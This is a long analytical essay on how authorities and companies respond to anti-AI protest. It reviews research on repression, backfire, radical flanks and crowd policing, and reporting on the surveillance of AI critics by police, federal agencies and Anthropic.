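In *"Smart" Repression*, the sociologists Smithey and Kurtz use that term for tactics that authorities design to demobilize a movement without provoking backfire. They arrange the ways of demobilizing protesters on a scale that starts with shootings and beatings, followed by weapons such as pepper spray, then intimidation and manipulation. Next comes soft repression, which weakens a movement by nonviolent means such as ridicule and stigma, and last are people who censor themselves without any threat. They expect outrage to become less likely with each step away from violence.

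In December 2011, Russian authorities required schools to hold exams on three particular days to discourage young people from joining protests for fair elections. Exams could keep students from rallies without giving photographers anything to show. In the United States, a 2002 manual told staff who organized President George W. Bush's public appearances to avoid physical contact with demonstrators and to consider, before acting against them, whether doing so would cause worse publicity than leaving them alone. The FBI reportedly advised American cities in 2011 to clear the Occupy movement's camps when the press was least likely to be present, but pictures of officers using pepper spray on Occupy protesters still spread widely and damaged the authorities.

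Companies use such tactics too. In her handbook for public relations managers, Denise Deegan complains that a Greenpeace campaign forced Shell to spend an extra £38.5 million on disposing of an offshore installation. She advises companies to understand activists and negotiate with them, which can make them less confrontational.

These examples show that authorities worry about backfire, but not that the tactics shrink movements. The concept also covers morally very different conduct, from rigging an exam timetable to opening a conversation, and Smithey and Kurtz leave open whether all of it counts as repression. The San Francisco officers who offered Stop AI the sidewalk may have wanted to avoid an ugly video or simply to treat people decently, and onlookers would have seen the same thing either way. A company that ignores a hunger strike gives the public little to be angry about, unless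 the striker comes to serious harm.

### Protest, police violence and votes in the 1960s

*Agenda Seeding* (Wasow 2020) used elections to measure how white Americans reacted to Black-led protest. For each county, Omar Wasow recorded whether a protest had taken place within 100 miles in the two years before each presidential election from 1964 to 1972. He compared each county with itself at other elections and with similar counties that had no protest nearby. He took the Democratic share of the vote as a sign of support for the movement, because the Democrats had become the party of civil rights. Some of his estimates covered only counties that were at least 90% white, where the county's vote is a good guide to how white people voted.

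The places where riots broke out may have been turning against the Democrats anyway, so Wasow used rainfall to separate the effect of the violence from that trend. After an assassin killed Martin Luther King Jr. on April 4, 1968, 137 violent protests followed that month, about 95% of them within a week. Rain keeps people off the streets, but a wet week in April should not otherwise affect how a county votes in November. If dry counties moved away from the Democrats more than wet ones did, the violence is the likely reason.

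| Protest near the county | Change in the Democratic share of the vote |
|---|---|
| Nonviolent, 1964–72 | Up about 1.6 points |
| Violent, 1964–72 | Down 2.2 to 5.4 points |
| Violent, April 1968, comparing similar counties | Down 1.6 to 1.8 points |
| Violent, April 1968, using rainfall | Down 5.6 to 7.9 points |

Rainfall earlier or later that April had no clear link with the vote, which supports Wasow's reasoning. But the rainfall method gives an effect at least three times as large as the ordinary comparison does for the same events, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size. Using an estimate of about two points, Wasow calculated that the Democrat Hubert Humphrey would probably have beaten Richard Nixon in 1968 without the violence.

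The estimates for nonviolent protest combine marches that police attacked with marches they left alone. Wasow's evidence about police force comes from the wording of 3,213 newspaper articles on 500 randomly chosen protests. Reporters still wrote mostly about rights when police attacked nonviolent protesters, but turned to riots and disorder when protesters used violence, even if police had held back. Serious police violence also brought more coverage. This evidence suggests that attacking peaceful protesters gives them more publicity without making it less sympathetic.

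Civil rights leaders acted on the same reasoning. In Birmingham, Alabama, in 1963, they sent teenagers on a march because they expected the authorities to overreact, according to Smithey and Kurtz in *Rethinking Repression*. Police turned fire hoses and dogs on the marchers, and President John F. Kennedy went on television to call for sweeping legislation. The share of Americans who named civil rights as the country's most important problem rose from about 5% in December 1962 to 48% by the middle of 1963, then fell almost as quickly.

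Wasow's results may not apply to a movement with one or two violent incidents. He studied a period in which more than 750 Black-led protests became violent, and he says a smaller number might have had a different effect or none. The political scientist Ryan Enos also advised caution, telling Stanford Social Innovation Review that the riots of the 1960s came near a peak of racial tension and did far more damage than recent unrest.

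Protesters who use violence can also benefit from backfire, as some did in Bolivia. *When Does Lethal Repression Fail?* (Bjork-James, 2024) analyzed 48 Bolivian conflicts, each with at least three deaths, and found that movements won in 57–58% of the cases in which they faced deadly repression. They were as likely to win when protesters had killed people in self-defense as when they had not. But these were mass movements that could rebuild a road blockade every time soldiers cleared it. Bjork-James thinks they succeeded by showing that the government could not control the streets, which takes far more people than AI protest has attracted. Repression consistently succeeded against armed groups and in conflicts between two political parties, where killings may have caused too little outrage outside the victims' own side.

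### When people dislike the protesters but support the cause

The protesters in Wasow's study belonged to a group that the law had long mistreated. Climate activists who block roads are closer to AI protesters, since they obstruct other people to prevent a future danger. Joly, Wagner and Carstens (2025), in *Worth the Risk?*, showed 1,698 people in Germany one of three versions of a news story about a climate protest near the transport ministry in Berlin. In one version the protesters gathered in a park, in another they blocked the street, and in the third they blocked the street and drivers attacked them. Readers rated the protesters' actions and demands on a scale from 1 to 11.

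Average support for the actions was 8.0 for the park, 5.9 for the blockade and 5.6 for the blockade with the attack. Support for the demands was about the same in all three groups, so although readers disliked the blockade, it didn't turn them against climate policy. The drivers' violence didn't increase sympathy for the protesters. Green Party voters, the activists' natural allies, rated the blockade lower when drivers attacked the activists than when there was no violence.

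Martin's account of injustice may explain why the violence didn't help. Readers probably saw the drivers as victims too, because the blockade had trapped them in a dispute with the government. Police who beat people for standing in a park would have no such excuse. The violence in the experiment was mild, for ethical reasons. The researchers recruited participants through social media and an email list, so the sample was more male and more left-leaning than Germany as a whole. Even so, 23% of participants who read about the gathering in the park later said the activists had blocked a street, so a reputation for disruption can evidently affect what people remember about a lawful protest.

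Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two studies with similar results, one of 178 Australian students and one of 511 people in Britain. Participants disliked activists who blockaded and spray-painted property, but the researchers found no evidence of lower support for the wider climate movement or for climate action.

Other experiments also found that protest can damage its cause. Stanford Graduate School of Business summarizes six, on subjects including animal rights and abortion, in which extreme protest made people identify less with the movement. In *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement and Climate Mitigation*, people who learned of actions such as blocking public transport or damaging infrastructure became less willing to join the climate movement and less supportive of policies such as a carbon tax, and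 more extreme actions had larger effects.

All of these studies found that disruption makes the disrupters unpopular, but they disagree about whether it also makes their cause unpopular. Opinions about climate change may be hard to shift because most people formed them years ago. A blockade could do more harm to a newer cause if that is how someone first hears of the cause. Even when opinion on policy holds steady, the activists' unpopularity may hurt recruitment, because someone who thinks they are unreasonable is unlikely to attend their next meeting.

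### Whether radicals help or harm moderates

A radical flank is the part of a movement with more extreme tactics or demands than the rest. It might make moderates look reasonable by comparison, or make the whole movement look dangerous. The sociologist Herbert Haines, who coined the term "radical flank effect", studied donations to seven major civil rights organizations between 1952 and 1970. Waging Nonviolence (2022) cites his work as evidence that radicals can increase support for moderates. But a movement that is growing for other reasons may bring moderates more money and can also produce radicals.

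*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two experiments on a total of 2,772 people. In the first, participants read about one animal rights group and then about a second, moderate one. The second group was the same for everyone, but the first group's demands and tactics varied. The first group wanted either better conditions on farms or an end to all human use of animals. It either held peaceful marches or used radical tactics, such as blocking traffic, keeping people out of meat producers' offices and throwing animal blood on streets and trucks. In some versions its activists also advocated violence. The second experiment repeated the test with climate groups.

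Support for the moderate group was higher when the other group used radical tactics. In the animal rights experiment the average rose from 5.01 to 5.25, and in the climate experiment from 69.3 to 73.2 on a wider scale. Both increases are about a seventh of a standard deviation, which measures how much people's answers vary. In the animal rights experiment, average support for the other group was 3.94 when it marched peacefully and 2.99 when it used radical tactics, a drop about four times as large as the moderates' gain. Radical demands made no clear difference to support for the moderates.

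If the result carried over to AI protest, PauseAI could benefit from Stop AI's blockades, such as chaining doors, rather than from its demand for a permanent ban. But the experiment combined blockades with calls for violence, so it cannot show which had the effect. Participants also read about both groups within minutes, which Simpson and colleagues acknowledge may have made them more likely to contrast the two. People who hear about a blockade in one month and a lawful group in another may remember only that both oppose AI.

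Outside the laboratory, researchers polled the British public just before and just after a wave of Just Stop Oil protest in 2022, long before the group's members received their heaviest sentences. Support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group, rose from 50.4% to 53.7%, according to Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026). The fund has an interest in the result because it gives money to disruptive climate activists. The study, *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024), shares an author with the experiments, so the two results are not fully independent. The rise may also have had other causes, such as unrelated news about the climate.

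Other tests are less favorable to the theory. The climate experiment that found less support for a carbon tax also showed no gain for a moderate group. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, reports one experiment on a British campaign about university catering and another on opposition to fracking in the United States. A radical flank increased support for the moderates in the British experiment, but its only effect in the American one was to reduce support for the radicals. Smithey and Kurtz cite research by Kurt Schock and Erica Chenoweth in which nonviolent campaigns were less likely to succeed when they had a radical flank. Simpson and colleagues cite work by the same two scholars that found no effect. The evidence suggests that disruptive but nonviolent radicals sometimes help moderates a little, but more often make no difference to them.

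AI campaigners and commentators already argue about this. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest, co-wrote the Just Stop Oil study. She told Transformer, in *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, that a radical flank can bring an issue to public attention. She gave the example of Insulate Britain, whose roadblocks were unpopular but, according to the lab's research, helped more moderate groups win changes in policy. But she said violence can "bring the whole movement down". The writer Anton Leicht fears that a protest movement would tie reasonable AI safety organizations to "perceived crackpot protesters". The attack on Altman's home makes that association more likely, because the accused man had posted on PauseAI's chat server.

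### Public opinion on AI and its opponents

Public opinion leans towards regulating AI. Transformer reported that 72% of people in Britain told the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organization, that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in 2023. Ipsos polling also shows growing doubt worldwide that AI companies behave fairly and ethically. Felix De Simone, an organizing director at PauseAI US, told Transformer that a pause was "broadly popular with the US public", though his group has an interest in that being true.

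Polls that find support for more AI regulation do not show whether people want a pause, a permanent ban or only a few safety rules. They also do not show how much people care, since someone who favors stricter rules may still vote entirely on the price of groceries. The civil rights movement's most striking gain in 1963 was in the share of people who ranked civil rights as the most important issue. Where most people already favor stricter rules, protesters who want them need to make the issue urgent more than they need to change minds. Disruption may help them do that, even if it makes them unpopular.

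Support for regulating AI does not show whether the public approves of chaining OpenAI's doors or thinks a week in jail for it was too harsh. The British survey also came before the attack on Altman's home, so it cannot show how the attack affected the campaigners' reputation. The attack could have made people less willing to side with the campaigners without making them less worried about AI.

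## How police conduct at a protest changes what the crowd does

The people closest to an arrest watch how the officers behave, and some decide on the spot whether to object, go home or fight. American police have changed how they handle protest crowds several times since the 1960s, usually after protests that went badly.

### Three styles of protest policing

Until the 1970s, American police relied on what sociologists call *escalated force*. *Policing Protests* (Maguire and Oakley, 2020), a guide for police departments, explains that police assumed protesters would back down if officers showed enough force, so officers who met resistance used more. Police generally refused to meet organizers beforehand because they regarded protest as illegitimate, according to *Strategic Incapacitation and the Policing of Occupy Wall Street in New York* (Gillham, Edwards and Noakes, 2013). In 1968 the Kerner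 Commission, which President Lyndon Johnson had appointed to study urban riots, reported on disorder in 24 cities. In half of the cases, police actions had come immediately before the violence.

During the 1970s and 1980s many police departments adopted *negotiated management*. Soule and Davenport attribute the change to the preceding unrest, the Kerner report and two court decisions, *Brandenburg v. Ohio* and *Watts v. United States*, which protected heated political speech. Organizers applied for a permit, and the police used the application to discuss the route, the timing and how much disruption they would tolerate. Each side could appoint a liaison. People who wanted to be arrested could arrange it in advance, for instance by agreeing where they would sit and when officers would lead them away.

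Maguire and Oakley credit this style with fewer and milder clashes. But the protest wave of the 1960s had also ended, so the crowds may have been calmer for other reasons. In *Describing and Accounting for the Trends in US Protest Policing, 1960−1995*, Rafail, Soule and McCarthy (2012) caution that scholars had based their claims of softer policing largely on "rather unsystematic observation".

Negotiating with protesters lost favor among police after the 1999 World Trade Organization meeting in Seattle. Radical groups believed that protests planned with the police achieved nothing, and they used email and mobile phones to block streets without a permit. Police lost control of the crowd, used tear gas and made more than 600 arrests, while demonstrators caused millions of dollars in damage. Norm Stamper, the police chief, resigned and later called using gas on nonviolent people the worst mistake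 of his career. Many other chiefs concluded that negotiation had left Seattle unprepared. The attacks of September 11, 2001 then led police to worry that terrorists might target large gatherings.

*Securitizing America* (Gillham, 2011) calls the style that emerged *strategic incapacitation*. Police try to make disruption impossible by closing off space, watching protesters closely and detaining people they expect to cause trouble. Before trade talks in Miami in 2003, the city banned groups of eight or more from gathering in public for over 30 minutes without a permit. Police then arrested union members on their way to permitted events, along with reporters and bystanders. Most of them were held overnight and released with all charges dropped, Gillham reports. This style can be expensive. In 2014 New York agreed to pay $18 million over arrests at the 2004 Republican convention.

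| | Escalated force | Negotiated management | Strategic incapacitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main period | Until the 1970s | 1970s to 1990s | Since about 1999 |
| Communication | Little | Two-way, through permits | Selective and mostly one-way |
| Disruption | Police tolerate little | Police tolerate a lot if organizers arrange it first | Police decide alone what to tolerate |
| Arrests | Frequent | Last resort, sometimes planned with protesters | Selective, sometimes before any crime |
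| Force | Heavy, often indiscriminate | Last resort | Selective, with weapons such as pepper spray |
| Surveillance | Moderate | Low | Extensive |

The dates are approximate because departments differ. Reynolds-Stenson (2017) still described negotiated management as the current American approach. In 2011, three Occupy activists in Salt Lake City met a deputy police chief before setting up their camp. Overnight camping was illegal in the park they had chosen, so he arranged a permit. New York police used barricades and pepper spray against Occupy protesters that autumn.

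### How a crowd turns against the police

Escalated force fits an old theory of crowds. The French writer Gustave Le Bon argued in 1895 that people in a crowd lose their individual judgment and catch one another's emotions. If he was right, police would have to control everyone present, because anyone might turn violent. Psychologists have since rejected this theory. In their Elaborated Social Identity Model, Stephen Reicher, Clifford Stott and their colleagues argue that people in a crowd keep their judgment but think of themselves more as members of a group, and that how the police treat them affects which group they feel they belong to.

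Suppose 300 people join a march, and ten of them have come to fight the police. The other 290 think the ten are foolish. Someone throws a bottle. The officers can't see who threw it, so they treat the whole march as dangerous and drive everyone back with batons. A woman who thought she was acting lawfully has been shoved for holding a sign, and now she thinks the police are attacking the protest itself.

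This gives her something in common with the ten, since the police are treating them all as enemies. She starts to agree with what the ten have been saying about the police. She may not throw anything herself, but she is less likely to object when somebody else does. Earlier, the people next to the bottle-thrower might have told him to stop or pushed him out of the march. This self-policing, as it is called in the model, ends when the moderates no longer see the police as fair. The ten now have protection, an audience and perhaps 20 or 30 new allies. The officers see more people resisting and conclude that they were right about the crowd.

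Researchers watched part of this process at an environmental protest in Britain. Respectable local residents had kept their distance from the more radical activists. After the police treated everyone alike, the residents began to see themselves as radicals and the activists as part of their own group. They also made the police a second target of their protest, accusing officers of colluding with private contractors and arresting people indiscriminately.

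Under the model, officers should arrest someone who throws a bottle, tell everyone else that the march can continue, and keep riot squads nearby but out of sight. Police in Washington did the opposite at Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017. After some protesters broke windows and set fire to a limousine, officers penned in the surrounding crowd and arrested 234 people, including journalists and medics. Only 21 pleaded guilty, and the rest were acquitted or had their charges dropped.

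This advice is hard to follow because officers have to find one person among 300, and those in ordinary uniforms are more exposed if the crowd attacks them. Maguire and Oakley accept that this exposure is a valid concern, which is why they want riot squads close by. The model also does little to explain why somebody threw the first bottle. Much of the evidence for the model comes from observing crowds and listening to participants, and people who fought the police have a reason to say that the police started it.

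### Football fans and liaison officers

The best-known test of the model involved football fans at the 2004 European Championship in Portugal. English fans had a reputation for rioting abroad. Only one of Portugal's two main police forces had built the model into its plans.

The Polícia de Segurança Pública (PSP) covered the major cities, including all the places where England played. Its officers walked among the fans in pairs and in ordinary uniforms, chatted with them, and explained what behavior they would tolerate. Riot squads waited out of view. The Guarda Nacional Republicana (GNR), which covered small towns and rural areas, preferred a more visible force that reacted to trouble after it started. English fans caused very little collective violence in most places, but riots broke out in Albufeira, a small resort in the GNR's area.

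This comparison is stronger than most because the fans came from the same country for the same tournament. But they chose their own towns, and a beach resort may attract people who want to drink all night, while fans in the host cities had a match to attend. The comparison also involves only two police forces, so any other difference between them could explain the result. Stott and Otto Adang, two of the four researchers who studied the tournament, had helped develop the advice that the PSP followed, so they had a stake in its success.

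Police can also help football fans do what they came to do, which is see a match, by directing them to the stadium and the bars. They can help many marchers by closing a road for them. But someone who has come to shut a company's doors wants to do what the police are there to prevent.

Police in Sweden and Britain have applied similar ideas to political protest. Sweden introduced dialogue officers after riots at a European Union summit in Gothenburg in 2001, during which police shot and wounded protesters. These officers talk to organizers beforehand, stay with the crowd during the protest and carry messages between protesters and commanders. In England, reform followed the death of Ian Tomlinson, a bystander whom an officer pushed to the ground near protests in London in 2009. The national police inspectorate warned that indiscriminate force could unite a crowd against the police and recommended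 changes based on the model, and forces then set up liaison teams.

Liaison could reduce violence in ordinary ways. If a march stops because an ambulance needs to pass, a liaison officer can tell people so before they decide the police have trapped them. When police arrest someone, the liaison officer can explain why and say that the march will go on.

The evidence that liaison policing reduces violence is weak. Researchers in England and Sweden have mostly studied it by following particular operations, as Stott, Martin Scothern and Hugo Gorringe did in a 2013 study of English liaison policing. Neither country assigned liaison teams to protests at random, and organizers who are willing to talk to the police probably run calmer protests anyway, so a protest with liaison officers may be peaceful largely for other reasons. Police who use dialogue officers may also use tougher methods, since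 Gillham and colleagues cite research that found elements of strategic incapacitation in Sweden.

Activists also have a reason to be wary of friendly officers. In their guide for police, Maguire and Oakley say that talking directly to organizers is the most important way to learn about a protest. An organizer who explains her plans to a liaison officer may get a better route for her march, but she also gives the police intelligence. Many protesters were reluctant to speak even to Maguire and Oakley because they worried the guide would help police suppress protests.

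### Fair treatment and willingness to break the law

Surveys of protesters allow a more direct test of one part of the model, the claim that unfair policing makes violence seem acceptable. Criminologists call the fairness of an authority's methods *procedural justice*. It covers whether officers are polite and make decisions neutrally, not whether a person likes the result. A protester can be furious about her arrest and still think the officers treated her decently.

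Maguire and Oakley cite research suggesting that people remember bad treatment by police more strongly than good treatment. If so, an officer who twists one protester's arm could undo much of the goodwill his colleagues earned by being patient all afternoon.

In 2012, researchers surveyed 347 Occupy participants in New York and 136 in Washington. *Attitudes among Occupy DC Participants about the Use of Violence against Police* (Maguire, Barak and colleagues, 2018) reports that 31.5% of the Washington respondents thought it reasonable to push or shove officers, 16.9% to hit or kick them, and 10.9% to use a weapon or throw harmful objects. In both cities, participants who thought the police had acted unfairly or used unjust force were more likely to support violence against officers. These perceptions were more strongly associated with support for violence than any other factor the researchers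 measured, including race.

But the survey recorded opinions only once. Someone who already hated the police would probably call them unfair and also approve of hitting them, even if every officer she met had been polite. The Washington sample was also small, so 10.9% of it is about 15 people. Maguire worked on both the surveys and the guide that recommends fair treatment, so the research and the advice are not independent.

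Earlier research had linked perceived injustice to support for violence against police and to protesters' own reports of using it. *The effects of procedural justice on civil disobedience* (Snipes, Maguire and Tyler, 2019) used surveys from Oakland, New York and Washington to examine willingness to break the law nonviolently instead.

Police conduct may affect disruption less than it affects violence against officers, because that violence is at least partly about the officers, whereas a person who blocks OpenAI's door is angry with OpenAI. *How Climate Protesters Perceive Injustice and Justify Breaking the Law* draws on interviews with 106 people involved with Extinction Rebellion in the Netherlands. Their grievances included unfair treatment by police, but also their own futures, government inaction and the unequal effects of climate change. They justified disruption by the urgency of the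 problem and the past success of civil disobedience, and polite policing can't do much to change either.

Fair treatment could even make blockades more common, if it reassures people who had stayed away because they feared being beaten. Police who mainly want to avoid injuries might accept that, but those who want fewer blockades would see it as a drawback.

### Protesters who want to be arrested

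Police using negotiated management can handle protesters who want to be arrested, as long as the protesters will discuss it with them. The protesters get their photograph, the officers avoid a struggle, and everyone knows when the road will reopen. Negotiation works less well when a group wants to stop a business from operating. The activists who rejected it before the Seattle protests understood that an arrest arranged to suit the police also ends the blockade when the police choose.

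During the first week of Occupy Wall Street's camp in New York, in September 2011, the movement's assembly decided not to seek permits or have any liaison with the police. At the end of that week, police surrounded groups of marchers with orange netting, and an officer pepper-sprayed two women who were already inside it. Officers arrested more than 80 people, some of whom were reportedly standing on the sidewalk. Local papers covered the events on their front pages, and more people visited the camp.

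Police had put barricades around the activists' first choice of site before the camp existed, so the refusal did not start the harsh policing. Gillham and colleagues describe each side as adapting to the other's last move. They observed protests in New York around one and two months after the camp began. For the opening weeks they relied on sources such as news reports and activists' own accounts, which may favor the protesters over the police.

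Police methods did protect the financial district on November 17, when activists tried to block the entrances to Wall Street. Police had closed off 12 blocks and let in only workers with credentials. They arrested more than 150 people, and the blockades failed. Barriers work better than conversation for keeping a workplace open when people are determined to close it.

The policing also affected people who had followed the rules. That evening thousands of union members and Occupy supporters held a rally with a permit and then marched to the Brooklyn Bridge. Police barricades turned a walk of a few minutes into about an hour, much of it spent standing still in the cold. Many people went home at the first opening. Under the model, this works against the police because it annoys the moderates who might restrain everyone else.

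Even when a group refuses to negotiate, officers can still distinguish between its members and the people around them. They can remove six people from a doorway without speaking to the group's leaders and still tell 100 others where they may stand. The model's main prediction is about those 100 people. It does not predict that polite officers will persuade the six to leave.

Some blockades leave police little time for dialogue. In January 2015, Black Lives Matter protesters chained themselves to concrete-filled barrels on a highway near Boston during the morning commute. An ambulance carrying an 82-year-old man with a broken neck had to divert to a hospital without a trauma center. Officers who spend an hour talking with protesters in such a case risk somebody else's life.

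### The offer of the sidewalk

Stop AI's Saturday blockade of OpenAI in February 2025 was much less urgent, so the officers had time to offer the protesters the chance to move to the sidewalk before citing anyone.

The offer let each person keep protesting without being arrested. Before the protest, Stop AI had said that at least six people would risk arrest by sitting in front of the doors, but police arrested three for trespassing, according to FOX LA's *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters*. The offer may have persuaded some of the others to move, or they may have lost their nerve earlier, or the group may have exaggerated its numbers. The offer also showed anyone watching that the police objected to the blocked door and not to the message. Jenkins later thanked the police for working to "fairly accommodate the protest", according to the San Francisco District Attorney's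 *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors*. The protesters' refusal helped the prosecution, because it showed that they had stayed by choice.

The offer could not end the blockade, because the protesters had come to obstruct. Decent treatment that day also did not keep everyone away afterwards. That December, Reichstadter announced that he would keep protesting at OpenAI, and police arrested him there the next day, KQED reported.

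There is also little reason to think the offer prevented violence. In the imaginary march, the danger came from ten people who wanted a fight, and there is no sign that anyone at the OpenAI protest wanted one. A few people sitting calmly in front of a chain would probably have stayed calm even if the officers had been rude to them. The offer might matter more at a larger protest, where officers cannot know who has come to cause trouble.

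The protest at Anthropic in November 2026 was closer to that situation, though much of the crowd had left by the time of the arrests. Pho reported that police said they would ticket the four people they had detained, give them a court date and release them. As officers dragged one of them away, the crowd chanted "Stop AI!" This fits the model, which predicts that a crowd will stay focused on its original grievance if the police leave its lawful members alone. But this was only one chant, and the crowd might have shouted the same thing under rougher treatment. A better test would compare this protest with a similar one at which officers cleared the sidewalk as well as the door.

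## Monitoring activists and labelling them extremists

Intelligence analysts try to work out from people's words and associations which critics of AI might one day attack someone, which is harder than it was for officers to see who was blocking OpenAI's door. American police, federal agencies and at least one AI company have done this kind of monitoring. Much of what the public knows about it comes from leaked documents, and some reporters and commentators have claimed more than the documents support.

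### What the intelligence reports contain

In May 2026, WIRED's *US law enforcement warns of "anti-tech extremism" as AI hatred grows* described more than 1,000 pages of unpublished reports from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the FBI and fusion centers. Fusion centers are about 80 offices, created after the September 11 attacks, where federal, state and local agencies share intelligence. In one report, analysts at the New York Police Department's intelligence bureau predicted that upheaval from AI over the next five years might fuel large protests that "devolve into civil unrest and anti-tech violent extremist activity". *Anti-tech extremism* generally means violence, or support for violence, against technology and the people who build it. According to WIRED, no public DHS or FBI guide to domestic extremism had used the New York analysts' term.

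The New York analysts also discussed the Zizians, a small group with obsessive beliefs about AI. Prosecutors had charged three of its members with murder. The analysts expected "paranoid views regarding AI" to spread after the group's trial, and described the group's belief that a godlike AI is coming and that people must make sure it shares human morality. As WIRED noted, many AI researchers and even AI companies hold a less extreme version of that belief. Police who treated the belief itself as a warning sign would also have to suspect researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton.

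Other reports in the collection are more routine. Analysts at a fusion center in western Pennsylvania warned that foreign states, criminals and extremists might target data centers, a warning that a security office might give about any expensive building. These reports are forecasts and do not show that police arrested or investigated anyone for an opinion. WIRED nevertheless concluded that the Trump administration was using domestic surveillance to "criminalize speech and assembly" that challenged its ideology. It had some reason to worry, since New York police and the FBI had monitored the private group chat of activists who organized volunteers to watch immigration hearings.

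Some later coverage went much further. da Costa, in *Why the FBI Now Sees "AI Criticism" as Domestic Terrorism*, told readers that their criticism of AI could put them in a fusion center report. The FBI's published position contradicts that headline. The FBI and DHS (2022) wrote jointly that "mere advocacy of political or social positions" and strong rhetoric do not count as violent extremism, and that the FBI may not investigate anyone solely for speech that the First Amendment protects. But writing a general warning is not an investigation of a particular person, so analysts can discuss protected speech at length in one without breaking that rule.

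The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philly police said anti-AI posts on social media suggest data centers could* (2026) described the December 2025 bulletin by Philadelphia police analysts that Hetznecker criticized. It reported that about three of the bulletin's 13 pages concerned data centers and that the analysts drew on news articles, a journal article and DHS reports. The analysts had "medium confidence" that data centers in the region could face attacks, but admitted that they lacked specific information about any plan.

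The analysts' evidence varied widely in quality. The Intercept drew attention to the weakest items, including a Facebook meme and references to a fictional anti-robot movement in the science fiction novel *Dune*. The Inquirer reported that some people had also written about burning data centers down or visiting them with explosives. Most people would want the police to read posts like those, but the analysts also treated "disruptive First Amendment activity" as an indicator of risk from violent extremists, so a lobby sit-in like the one in Washington could make the danger of an arson attack seem greater.

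The posts were public and the Inquirer described their authors as unidentified, so the bulletin shows analysts reading posts rather than following particular campaigners. A police spokesman declined to tell the newspaper whether the monitoring was continuing.

### The warning about foreign influence

In September 2026, federal officials also labelled opponents of AI as people serving a foreign power. On September 14, President Trump posted that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers and that only China was happy about it. He also called people who say that AI will destroy the world "Revolutionaries for a Bad and Evil Cause". That group includes most of the pause movement and several people who run AI laboratories.

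*Feds Target AI Critics As "Foreign Agents"* (Klippenstein, 2026) reports that the Justice Department issued a warning about demonstrations and other public activity two days after the posts began. The department said that people who further the propaganda or goals of a foreign power must notify the government or risk prosecution. It did not mention any particular protest, but Klippenstein inferred from the timing that AI's opponents were the target and wrote that the administration had "declared war" on them.

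Congressional Republicans had been asking the department to act. In June, Senator Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked it to investigate foreign efforts to turn Americans against data centers. His main example was Neville Roy Singham, an American technology entrepreneur in Shanghai. Cotton alleged that nonprofits in Singham's network had campaigned against American AI infrastructure with the Chinese government as their "ultimate paymaster". He complained that prosecutors had not charged any of them under the Foreign Agents Registration Act. Leading Republicans on a House committee asked the FBI and the White House to brief them on similar concerns.

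Even if Cotton is right about those nonprofits, his allegation may not apply to anyone else. The law he cited covers people who act at the order or request of a foreign power, or under its direction or control. A resident who opposes a data center because of her electricity bill is not acting for China, even if Chinese officials want the same result. Stop AI wants a worldwide ban, which would also close Chinese laboratories, and an agent of China would be unlikely to demand that.

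The warning could still deter people who have done nothing wrong. An immigrant without citizenship who reads that protesters may face prosecution over foreign influence might skip a march, even if a lawyer would tell her she is safe. Nobody has measured this effect, but the warning did not stop lawful protest altogether. Activists in 50 cities and college campuses walked out on October 20, about a month later.

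### Anthropic's security team

Companies monitor protesters too. In September 2026, *The American Prospect* published an article about Anthropic by Daniel Boguslaw, an investigative reporter who had also worked on the story about the federal and New York reports. Boguslaw argued in an interview with Hedges (2026), *How the Trump Admin. Is Expanding the Definition of 'Terrorism'*, that the security agencies need new threats to sustain themselves. The two best-known news stories on the subject therefore come partly from one journalist with a firm view, which is a reason to look closely at his evidence.

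Much of the evidence on monitoring comes from Anthropic itself. In a 2025 podcast interview, an Anthropic security manager described how Samdesk, a firm that detects risks for its clients, warned the company about an hour ahead that organizers had moved a protest earlier. Anthropic then took a visiting executive to a service entrance at his hotel. This did not harm the protesters or stop them from protesting.

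In August 2026, Anthropic advertised for an analyst to "identify, assess, track, and investigate global threats", and listed activism among those threats, next to terrorism and crime. Taken literally, that would make a peaceful march by PauseAI something to investigate. The advertisement doesn't show what the analyst would do in practice. A security team has to know about a march to plan for it, and a hurried recruiter could have described that work badly.

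Boguslaw calls Anthropic's approach "pre-crime", and Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* (2026) repeated the term in its headline. None of the Anthropic staff he quotes used it, but a manager at the company said the goal was to move from reacting to information to "proactive and predictive and preventative threat engagement". Bodyguards routinely try to predict threats, but this becomes more worrying when the list of threats includes activism.

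Anthropic did not respond to the Prospect's request for comment. In July it had told The Wall Street Journal, "We track concerning behavior over time through a person-of-interest process". The Journal found that Anthropic's security staff were already tracking several of the people involved in incidents the company reported to police, which suggests that the process identifies some of the right people. Judging it properly would also require knowing how many people on the list never did anything, who else sees their names and how names are removed.

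Anthropic has also reported one of its own users, who had told Claude that he had bought a rifle and had Amodei "in his sights". He later told a reporter that he was joking. The company refused to show police the messages, citing its internal policy, so police had to judge the threat without reading them. Boguslaw objects that Anthropic accused a man and then withheld the evidence, but the refusal can also be defended as protecting a customer's private conversations.

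The First Amendment restrains governments, not companies, so Anthropic may lawfully keep a file on a critic who has done nothing but speak. If it passes the file to the police, they receive information they might have had no grounds to collect themselves. Monitoring critics may also harm Anthropic's reputation. In August, Amodei blamed the public's dislike of AI on "a crisis of trust", and people are unlikely to trust the company more after learning from a job advertisement that it treats activism as a threat.

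### Why officials want early warning

People have attacked, or tried to attack, targets connected with AI. Before the attack on Altman's home in April 2026, someone fired at the house of an Indianapolis councilor who supported a data center project, and investigators reportedly found a note reading "No Data Centers", according to the Counter Extremism Project. Days after the Altman attack, a man got into Anthropic's lobby with an envelope bearing a senior executive's name, told a guard that the executive was "going to be killed", and said he needed to warn someone. The Wall Street Journal's *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* reported the encounter, which ended without violence or an arrest. A guard in that position cannot tell whether the man is dangerous, unwell or telling the truth, and would want any earlier information about him.

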